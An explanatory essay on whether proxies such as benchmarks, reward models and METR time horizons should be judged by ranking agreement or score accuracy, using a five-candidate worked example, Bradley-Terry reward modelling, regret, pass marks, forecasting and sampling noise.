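# Should Proxies Be Judged by Ranking Agreement or by Score Accuracy?

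## What does it mean to test a proxy by its ranking or by its scores?

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of another measure that is too costly, too slow or too vague to use directly. Universities admit students on exam marks because nobody can yet observe how those students will do over the next four years. Machine learning researchers rely heavily on proxies because they constantly have to compare things, such as thousands of answers to a question or dozens of rival models, and they can't have a panel of careful people judge each one.

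The things a proxy compares are *candidates*, and a candidate's *true score* is its value on the measure that really matters. A proxy has *ranking agreement* if it puts the candidates in the same order as their true scores do, and *score accuracy* if its numbers are close to the true scores. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high has perfect ranking agreement but mediocre score accuracy, so it is useful for finding the warmest room in a house but not for checking for a fever. People who test proxies in machine learning mostly test ranking agreement, but it isn't obvious that they should.

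### The benchmark and the reward model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, describes the procedure in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do anything they like with the training set, then rank their models on the test set. MMLU, a well-known benchmark for language models, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Executives quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders as a proxy for something like general usefulness, which is much harder to measure.

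A proxy can differ greatly from what it stands in for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, compared public test sets with what OpenAI's customers asked for. The public sets favoured tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18 percent of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

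According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. This justification depends on how the methods rank and leaves open how good either one is.

A *reward model* is a proxy for human judgement. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, which should be higher for answers people like better. Developers use reward models in two main ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains it further. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions, then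 collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model to make answers with a high reward more likely. The last step changes the model's *policy*, which is its probabilities over the possible answers to a prompt. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers train reward models on comparisons because nobody has true scores to train them on. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

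To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that serves equally well for ranking sports teams. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

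Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, a lead of 2 about 88 percent and a lead of 3 about 95 percent. Developers fit the reward model by making the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

on average over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer the person chose and $y_r$ is the other one. The loss for a single pair is about 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1, and about 1.31 if it trails by 1.

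This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 2 predict a 73 percent preference, and so do rewards of 103 and 102, so no number of comparisons can show which pair is right. The constant added to both rewards can even differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the usual RLHF objective.

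If a reward model gives 7 to a poem and 4 to a piece of tax advice, it doesn't follow that the poem is better work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring device, because it is trained on whether one answer should score above another, not directly on whether either is good. Developers who want a zero point have to choose one. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that answers written by its own labelers averaged 0. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for collecting comparisons between answers to different prompts. These would put scores for different prompts on a common scale, but adding the same constant to every score would still leave all the comparisons unchanged.

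Comparisons can determine the size of the differences between rewards as well as their order. In a Bradley-Terry model, doubling every reward keeps the order the same, but a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 2, and the predicted chance that the higher-reward option is preferred rises from 73 to 88 percent. With enough data, we can tell those two cases apart. Sun and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, a Bradley-Terry reward model approaches the true rewards, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows.

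The gaps may be unreliable in practice, because they mean what the formula says only if annotators' disagreements follow the logistic pattern that the model assumes. The data are also thin. Annotators typically compare a given answer in a reward model's training data only once, whereas the 130 language models on the public leaderboard that Sun and colleagues use for contrast had each taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

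Neither test fits the reward model well. A strict test of score accuracy requires a zero point that isn't in the data, and a test of order ignores what the data shows about the size of the gaps between scores.

### Five candidates and four proxies

To see what each test detects, suppose five candidates, A to E, have the true scores in the top row, and four proxies score them as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
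|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 82 |
| Proxy 1 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 41 |
| Proxy 2 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 83 | 81 |
| Proxy 3 | 61 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 82 |
| Proxy 4 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 82 |

Proxy 1 halves every score. Proxy 2 swaps the two best candidates, and Proxy 3 swaps the two worst. Proxy 4 gets four scores exactly right but scores A, the worst candidate, far too high.

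Write $t_i$ for the true score of candidate $i$, $p_i$ for its proxy score and $n$ for the number of candidates. The plainest test of score accuracy is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the two numbers:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - t_i|.$$

Proxy 1 is off by 25, 30, 35, 40 and 41, so its mean absolute error is 34.2. Proxy 2 is off by 3 on D and 1 on E and is exact on the other three, so its mean absolute error is 0.8.

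The plainest test of order is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs that the proxy puts the right way round:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } (p_i - p_j)(t_i - t_j) > 0}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Five candidates make ten pairs. Proxy 1 orders all ten correctly. Proxies 2 and 3 order nine correctly, and Proxy 4 orders only six correctly because it wrongly ranks A above the other four candidates.

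Pairwise ranking accuracy is the usual test for reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for one prompt at a time, then averages over prompts, and reports that current reward-model benchmarks focus mostly on it. Some benchmarks use a similar test. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model has to give its highest score to the one right answer out of four, so guessing earns 25 percent rather than 50. One of the benchmark's six domains also tests the size of the scores. It uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers, and gives credit when the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap among the right ones.

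*Kendall's tau* is pairwise accuracy on a scale from −1 to 1. It subtracts the wrongly ordered pairs from the correctly ordered ones and divides by all pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{n(n-1)/2} = 2 \times \text{pairwise accuracy} - 1,$$

where the second equation holds as long as there are no ties. *Spearman correlation* compares positions in the list. If $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's true rank and its rank under the proxy, then without ties

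$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so a single candidate far from its proper place can lower it sharply. Under Proxy 4, A moves four places and each of the other four candidates moves one. The squares add up to 20 and the correlation is 0, although six of the ten pairs are in the right order.

*Pearson correlation* works on the scores themselves and asks how nearly they fall on a rising straight line when plotted against the true ones. With $\bar p$ and $\bar t$ for the averages,

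$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}.$$

It is sensitive to the gaps between scores but not to their level or their unit. Halving every score leaves it at 1.

All these numbers describe the proxy. *Regret* describes what happens to somebody who relies on it. It is the true score lost by following the proxy instead of the truth, and when the task is to pick one candidate it is

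$$\text{regret} = \max_i t_i - t_k, \qquad \text{where } k \text{ is the candidate with the highest proxy score.}$$

| | Mean absolute error | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman | Pearson | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 (halves everything) | 34.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Proxy 2 (swaps the top two) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Proxy 3 (swaps the bottom two) | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 |
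| Proxy 4 (overrates the worst) | 8.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.01 | 32 |

A proxy's score error can be a poor guide to how well it orders candidates. The halving proxy has by far the largest mean absolute error of the four, yet choosing by its scores gives the best candidate. Proxy 4 has less than a quarter of that error, but choosing by its scores gives the worst candidate and a loss of 32 points, the largest possible here.

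The two tests are related, though. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering a reward model's mean squared score error also lowers an upper bound on its misordering of pairs. In a simple version of the idea, a proxy must put two candidates in the right order if its error on each is less than half the true gap between them. D and E are only 2 points apart, so errors below 1 would have guaranteed their order, but Proxy 2's error of 3 on D was enough to put them in the wrong order. A perfect order doesn't limit the size of the errors, however, as the halving proxy shows.

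Two proxies can also have equal pairwise accuracy but unequal regret. Proxies 2 and 3 each rank nine of ten pairs correctly, and they have the same Kendall's tau and Spearman correlation. But Proxy 2 swaps the top two items, which gives a regret of 2 points, while Proxy 3 swaps the bottom two, which gives no regret. Mean absolute error and Pearson correlation do differ between the proxies, but both are better for Proxy 2.

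The loss is only two points out of 82 because D and E happen to have close true scores. If E had truly been worth 120 and the proxy had still put it just below D, the same single wrong pair would have lost 40 points. The problem gets worse with more candidates. Suppose a proxy ranks 100 answers and repeats Proxy 4's mistake, lifting the worst answer to the top and leaving the other 99 in perfect order. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 98 percent, but a developer who uses it for best-of-n on those 100 answers will give the user the worst one. Conversely, a proxy that keeps E on top and reverses the order of A, B, C and D gets only four of the ten pairs right but has no regret.

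Regret depends on the decision being made. If the task were to drop the weakest of the five candidates, using Proxy 2 would lead to the right choice, while using Proxy 3 would mean dropping B, worth 60, and keeping A, worth 50.

### The case for ranking

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book about why benchmarking worked despite its flaws, Hardt (2026) argues for judging benchmarks by their rankings. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models tends to stay the same (Hardt's evidence here is mostly from image classification). If that is right, a score should not be read as measuring anything beyond its own test set, and requiring benchmarks to have accurate scores means requiring something they have never provided. Other researchers can use the order, and Hardt calls rankings "the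 primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the decision a reward model is used to make. They argue that a reward model is meant to help find good answers, so it only has to put any two answers in the right order. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward does this, so best-of-n returns the same answer if the reward is doubled, cubed or increased by 100. Requiring correct preference probabilities as well, as the Bradley-Terry model does, potentially makes the problem harder than the task requires.

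Together, these are strong arguments for testing a proxy by its ranking. The ranking is what carries over to other settings and what someone choosing between options needs, and the training data for reward models doesn't even contain absolute scores. But each argument depends on a condition. Hardt's depends on the ranking carrying over, and Hardt doubts that it does so as reliably for language models, which may have trained on material close to the test and which people often rank by combining results on many tasks. Sun and colleagues' argument depends on the user needing only the ranking. Razin and colleagues deny this for RLHF, where they find that the distance between scores matters even when every pair is ranked correctly.

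Real proxies also don't rank perfectly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models correctly predicted the preferences of labelers outside their training group 69.6 percent of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another, about 73 percent, but far from the complete agreement that makes an increasing transformation harmless. When a proxy gets some pairs wrong, it matters which ones. A plain count of correct pairs doesn't show this, so some measures give extra weight to the top of the list.

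## Which decisions need only the order, and which need the score?

To pick the best of five models, or the best of sixteen answers, you only need to know which one comes first. The proxy's scores can be very inaccurate as long as the right candidate gets the highest one. But people also use proxies to decide whether a better model is worth its price, or whether any model is safe enough to release, and even a perfect ranking isn't enough for those decisions.

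### Picking from a fixed list

Suppose somebody replaces every proxy score $p$ with $f(p)$, where $f$ is *strictly increasing*, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. Then, for any two candidates,

$$f(p_i) > f(p_j) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p_i > p_j,$$

so the candidate that came first still comes first. The same goes for drawing up a shortlist or dropping the weakest candidate. That is why Proxy 1 in the five-candidate example leads to E, the right choice, despite halving every score. The word "strictly" matters. Rounding the true scores to the nearest ten never reverses a pair, but it gives both D and E an 80, and anyone who breaks that tie by tossing a coin will lose 2 points half the time.

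Best-of-n sampling is the cleanest case. Write $r$ for the reward model, $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat y$ for the answer that $r$ scores highest among the $n$ sampled answers. Let $\hat y'$ be the pick of any other reward model from the same sample. If $r$ puts every pair of answers in the right order, then

$$r^*(x,\hat y) = \max_i r^*(x,y_i) \;\ge\; r^*(x,\hat y').$$

The equality holds because $r$ and $r^*$ order the answers the same way, so they have the same top answer. The inequality holds because no pick can beat the best answer in the sample. Both hold for every sample and therefore on average, so a perfectly ordered reward model is optimal for best-of-n. Razin and colleagues prove this to contrast best-of-n with RLHF. The missing zero point in reward models doesn't matter here either, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

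The result is narrow, though. The user gets the best answer in the sample, but the whole sample might be bad. The result also doesn't determine how large $n$ should be, since that depends on how much the best answer improves with more sampling and whether that improvement justifies the extra computing. And it only covers picking from a list of definite answers. A choice between two policies that produce answers at random depends on their average true scores, which can't be worked out from the order of the individual answers alone.

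### Pass marks, prices and sums

If the pass mark for the five candidates is 75, D and E should pass, because their true scores are 80 and 82. Proxy 1 ranks all five correctly, but its highest score is 41, so nobody passes. Proxy 2 puts D and E in the wrong order but scores both above 75 and everyone else below it, so the right two pass. Proxy 2 is therefore better for this decision, even though its ranking is worse.

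A pass mark doesn't require accurate scores everywhere. A proxy that gave 0 to A, B and C and 100 to D and E would work, because it would put every candidate on the correct side of the mark. An examiner who knew that Proxy 1 halves every score could lower the mark to 37.5. But the examiner can't learn about the halving from the ranking, and would first need the true scores of at least some candidates.

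Deciding whether a better model is worth its extra cost requires accurate gaps between scores. Suppose each point of true score is worth £100 a month to a company, and model E costs £150 a month more than model D. E's true score is two points higher, which is worth £200, so E is the better buy. Proxy 1 shows a gap of only one point, so a company relying on it would value the improvement at £100, buy D and be £50 a month worse off. A proxy that scored every model 10 points too high would still lead the company to buy E, because the gap between D and E would be correct.

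Real benchmarks can distort gaps far more than this. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give the example of Claude Opus and Qwen Plus, which score 91.3 and 90.4 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On SuperGPQA, a harder related test, the gap is over 20 points. Both models are close to the highest possible score on GPQA, so a buyer relying on it would see almost no reason to pay extra for the better one.

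Decisions that add scores together need more than the right order, because the total can rank answers wrongly even when each set of scores ranks them correctly. Suppose a developer has one reward for helpfulness and another for safety, and picks the answer with the higher sum. The first answer earns 6 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, for a total of 8, and the second earns 3 and 4, for a total of 7. Halving the helpfulness reward changes the totals to 5 and 5.5, so the second answer wins, although each reward still ranks the answers the same way. An answer is sure to win on any scale only if it leads on both rewards.

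This could easily happen with the test results that Wang and colleagues publish. They measured nine language models on four abilities: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting *sycophancy*, the habit of giving in to a user who pushes back. A different model leads on each, and the sycophancy scores are spread about twice as widely as the others. Wang and colleagues keep the four scales separate, but adding them up would put Mistral-Small-3.1-24B well ahead of Qwen3-8B, by 1.67 to 0.66. Halving the sycophancy scores, so that they are spread about as widely as the rest, would put Qwen3-8B very slightly ahead.

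Reward models fitted to comparisons have a kind of unit, since a lead of 1 means that about 73 percent of annotators should prefer the leading answer. But this unit measures how much people agree, not how much the difference matters. People might agree just as strongly that one answer is politer as that another is safer, and a developer who adds the two rewards would then give politeness and safety equal weight. Adding ranks instead avoids the problem of units, but adding or removing a candidate can then change the overall order of the others.

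Which errors matter depends on the decision. In the table below, all scores are positive, and "same" means the decision is the same whatever the scores are.

| Decision | Add 10 to every score | Double every score | Square every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best candidate | same | same | same |
| Decide whether a better candidate is worth a fixed extra cost | same | can change | can change |
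| Pick the best total over several tasks, when only one task's scores change | same | can change | can change |
| Estimate how long a growing score takes to double | can change | same | can change |
| Apply a pass mark of 75 | can change | can change | can change |

### Numbers that feed into a later step

Sometimes nobody consciously sets a pass mark, but a later step in a procedure uses the numbers anyway. Wang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, is a test that adapts to the model taking it. It gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each test item $x$ a difficulty $\beta_x$, and assumes that

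$$P(\text{model } m \text{ passes item } x) = \sigma(\theta_m - \beta_x).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a model competing against a test item. A model has an even chance of answering an item correctly when the item's difficulty $\beta$ equals the model's ability $\theta$, and such items are the most informative about its ability. The procedure therefore picks each new item by the margin between $\theta$ and $\beta$. If a model's ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search algorithm generates new items for it.

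To test how stable the difficulties were, Wang and colleagues removed one reference model at a time and re-estimated every difficulty. The order hardly changed, and each ability's lowest Spearman correlation with the original order was between 0.978 and 0.992. The median item's difficulty changed by only about 0.1 *logits*, the unit of this scale, but in every category at least one item moved by more than 10. A 10.4-logit increase in difficulty would lower a model's predicted chance of passing from 50 percent to about 1 in 33,000.

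They warn that preserving the ranks doesn't guarantee that later steps will behave the same way, because the predicted pass rates and the choice of items both depend on numerical margins. Their own results suggest the harm was limited in this case. The ability estimate for the removed model never moved by more than 0.082 logits, presumably because each estimate draws on hundreds of items and a few wild ones have little effect.

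They also found a mild, real example of Proxy 1. Two standard ways of estimating the difficulties gave nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.994, but for three of the four abilities, one method's scale was about 10% narrower than the other's.

In their data, one decision changes even though the order stays the same. They estimated how well five new models refuse harmful requests, first with a short adaptive test and then with all 293 items. Both estimates put the models in the same order, so their rank correlation would be 1. But Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scores 1.12 on the short test and 1.02 on the full one, and the reference models' range ends at 1.05. The short test therefore places it outside the range, where it may need new test items, while the full test places it inside.

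### Forecasting with time horizons

A ranking is not much use for forecasting. "Next year's best model will beat this year's" is probably true, but it tells nobody what next year's model will be able to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to supply a unit that means something outside the test. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve of the form

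$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \sigma\big(b(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50 percent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

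*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a forecaster uses such a unit. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the guess to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative. A ranking of models alone would not have given Cotra a number to forecast or to check against later results.

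Some errors in the horizons have little effect on the forecast. If METR's human testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the error would shift the date when models reach any given horizon by only a little over four months.

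Errors that differ between old and new models do more harm. When METR (2026) re-measured model horizons in January with a revised set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. Lowering weaker old models and raising stronger new ones can't put an old model above a new one, but it does make the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, horizons would grow about tenfold at the slower rate and about seventeenfold at the faster one.

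The hours on this scale are meaningful, but equal multiples of an hour don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

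This matters especially for claims that AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though it cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Whether a series accelerates depends on the scale. The scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 rise faster and faster, but their base-2 logarithms, 0, 1, 2 and 3, rise at a steady pace. Taking logarithms doesn't change their order, so a ranking can't show which description is right, and anyone who claims an acceleration has to justify the scale as well as the data.

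### Is even the best one good enough?

Suppose five models help with dangerous requests 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent of the time, and another five do so a thousand times less often. The ranking is the same in both groups. It is enough to identify the safest model in each, but not to determine whether that model is safe enough to release.

Leading AI laboratories deal with a version of this problem in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. These frameworks typically call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold works like a pass mark, except that the worry is that a model will score too high.

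Another such worry is that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR tried to estimate how much this is already happening at one laboratory in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

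The entire interval is above 1, so the order is fairly clear (progress is faster than it was), but the size of the speedup is much less clear. Progress that used to take a year would take about nine months at 1.3 times the old rate and four months at 3 times. If a laboratory had promised extra safeguards once the rate of progress doubled, this estimate would not show whether it had to add them yet. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

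Time horizons have a further difficulty when people use them as thresholds, which is that a 50 percent success rate may be the wrong level. On the curve above, the longest task that a model completes 80 percent of the time is

$$h_{80} = h \, e^{-(\ln 4)/b}.$$

If $b$ is about the same for every model, this is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so both double at the same rate. Either one is enough to forecast the trend, but somebody deciding whether to let a model run a power station unattended would need a different figure, probably for 99 percent or higher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish one because it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also found that AI agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of with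 automatic checks, so even the 50 percent figure may overstate their ability.

### Comparing with a reference candidate

A defender of ranking can answer much of this by adding a reference candidate that is only just acceptable and passing everyone who ranks above it. In the five-candidate example, Proxy 1 would give a reference with a true score of 75 a score of 37.5. D and E score higher and the other three score lower, so the right two pass, and nobody needs to know that the proxy halves every score.

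Somebody still has to decide whether the reference is acceptable, and they can't decide that from the ranking. But a perfect ranking greatly reduces the number of true scores needed. An examiner can check the true score of the middle candidate. If that candidate passes, so does every candidate above it, and the examiner only has to search the lower half. Five candidates require at most three true scores, and a thousand require at most ten.

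Relying on a single reference is risky when the ranking isn't perfect. Suppose A, with a true score of 50, is the reference for "just acceptable". B, C, D and E are all better and should pass. Proxy 4 overrates A and ranks it above the other four, so all four fail because of one bad score. Using several references of similar quality would help but would require more true measurements.

The reply can be extended to prices. A company could rank packages instead of models, and ask whether "E, for £150 more" beats "D at the old price". The reply can also cover sums, if someone ranks whole answers instead of adding up separate rewards. In principle, enough of these comparisons would reveal the size of every gap that matters. But a benchmark ranks models without their prices, so this needs a new and more ambitious proxy. Requiring that proxy to get the order right is almost as demanding as requiring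 accurate scores.

The reply is weakest when a new candidate ranks above every reference. Wang and colleagues tested five new models on four abilities, and 7 of the 20 results fell outside the range of their nine reference models. This is a particular problem for capability thresholds. If a small new model is less capable than one people have used safely for a year, the comparison is reassuring. But a laboratory's strongest new model will usually rank above all its earlier ones, so its rank doesn't show whether it has crossed a dangerous threshold or is only slightly better than the last.

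METR's tasks are a partial solution because they serve as reference points, each labeled with the time a human needs. These times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR has few of them, and Cotra notes that their human times are more often guessed than measured. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The model that upset Cotra's forecast had a 12-hour horizon, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its developer could be fairly confident that it was among the strongest models of its time, but could not say with the same confidence whether its horizon exceeded a 40-hour threshold.

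## Is the order easier to estimate than the scores?

The developer of the model with the 12-hour horizon could be surer of the model's rank than of its horizon. Ranks are often easier to estimate than scores, for two reasons. Some errors affect every candidate equally, so they cancel when candidates are compared. The remaining errors change the order only if they are large enough to make two candidates swap places. But neither reason always applies, and removing an error from the scores can even make the ranking worse.

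### Errors that cancel

Suppose a lenient marker gives every candidate about five points too many. This shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another, as it did for the proxy that scored every model 10 points too high. Adding more questions would reduce each candidate's chance error but not the marker's leniency, so the order would become correct while the scores remained about five points too high.

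Luck with the questions can cancel in the same way. If two models take the same test and it happens to be easy, both scores go up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the *standard error* of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance error:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question. If the models take separate tests, $\rho$ is 0 and the gap is noisier than either score by a factor of about 1.4. If the two standard errors are equal, the gap is less noisy than the scores only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. Any positive correlation still makes the gap less noisy than it would be with separate tests, and using the same questions takes no extra work. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally for this reason.

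### 51 percent against 49 percent

Take two models that would get 51 and 49 percent of all possible questions right, and test each on its own random sample. The standard error of a score $a$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The chance that the worse model comes out ahead is approximately

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\text{true gap}}{SE_{A-B}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

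| Questions per model | Standard error of each score | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 19% |
| 4,000 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 4% |
| 16,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.02% |

Each fourfold increase in questions halves the error in the scores. The first increase cuts the chance of a wrong order by a factor of five, and the second by a factor of more than 200.

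If both models answer the same 1,000 questions and their results have a correlation of 0.75, they would differ on only about 125 questions, and the better model would be right on about 73 of those. The standard error of the gap falls to 1.1 points and the chance of a wrong order to 4 percent, the same reduction as from using four times as many questions. The scores are no more accurate than before. With a correlation of 0.5, within the range Miller uses for some made-up models, the chance of a wrong order would be 10 percent.

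Engineers use *ordinal optimisation* to choose among many designs for a factory or a computer network. They can simulate each design roughly to estimate the order, instead of simulating each one long enough to learn its exact performance. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, credit Ho and colleagues with observing in 1992 that the order is quicker to learn than the values, and Dai with giving a fairly general proof in 1996.

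The textbook chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* compares this to holding a box in each hand. Most people can tell which is heavier, but few can say by how much. Its proof is short. Suppose there are $N$ candidates with $n$ samples each, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between any two true scores. Since errors below half the gap can't reverse a pair, a wrong order requires at least one candidate's average to miss its true score by $\Delta/2$ or more. For one candidate, the chance of missing by that much in a given direction is at most $e^{-n\beta}$, for some positive number $\beta$ that depends on the gap and the noise. Adding up both directions for all $N$ candidates gives

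$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le 2N e^{-n\beta}.$$

This falls exponentially as $n$ grows, while the typical error in a score falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The proof requires independent samples, a fixed gap above zero, and noise in which extreme values are very rare (technically, a finite moment generating function). Right-or-wrong marks always meet the last condition, but benchmark questions often aren't independent. For example, the 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. When Miller allowed for this with real models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, as if the test had only about 700 independent questions.

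Even when the conditions hold, the exponential decay can be slow. For the 51 and 49 percent models tested on separate questions, the chance of a wrong order falls roughly as $e^{-0.0004n}$. That factor is still 0.67 at 1,000 questions and drops below 0.002 at 16,000.

### Near ties and long lists

The number in that exponent is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires four times as many questions. If the two models' true accuracies were 50.1 and 49.9 percent, 16,000 questions each would still give each score a standard error of only 0.4 points, as before, but the chance of a wrong order would be 36 percent. Getting that chance down to 4 percent would take about 400,000 questions each. The scores are therefore easier to estimate than the order when two models are nearly tied.

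Someone who only wants a good model may not mind getting this order wrong, because choosing the worse of these two models loses just 0.2 points. The average regret is the gap times the chance of a wrong order. With 1,000 separate questions per model, that is 0.37 points for the first pair of models and only 0.09 for the near tie. At that sample size, the average regret is largest when the gap is about 1.7 points, where it reaches 0.38. This worst case falls to 0.19 at 4,000 questions and about 0.10 at 16,000, so it halves each time the number of questions quadruples, just as the score error does. The exponential advantage therefore holds only for a fixed gap as the test grows, and a guarantee that covers every possible gap improves only at the square-root rate.

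Long lists are harder to rank because each extra candidate is another chance for a lucky score. If one model has a true accuracy of 51 percent and its only rival has 49, the better one will score higher 96 percent of the time when each answers 4,000 questions. With 100 rivals at 49 percent, it will come first only about half the time. Increasing the test to 16,000 questions each reduces the chance of missing the best model to below 2 percent. But in practice, longer lists usually have smaller gaps between models too. A hundred models spread evenly between 40 and 60 percent are only 0.2 points apart, and no test of ordinary size will put them all in the right order.

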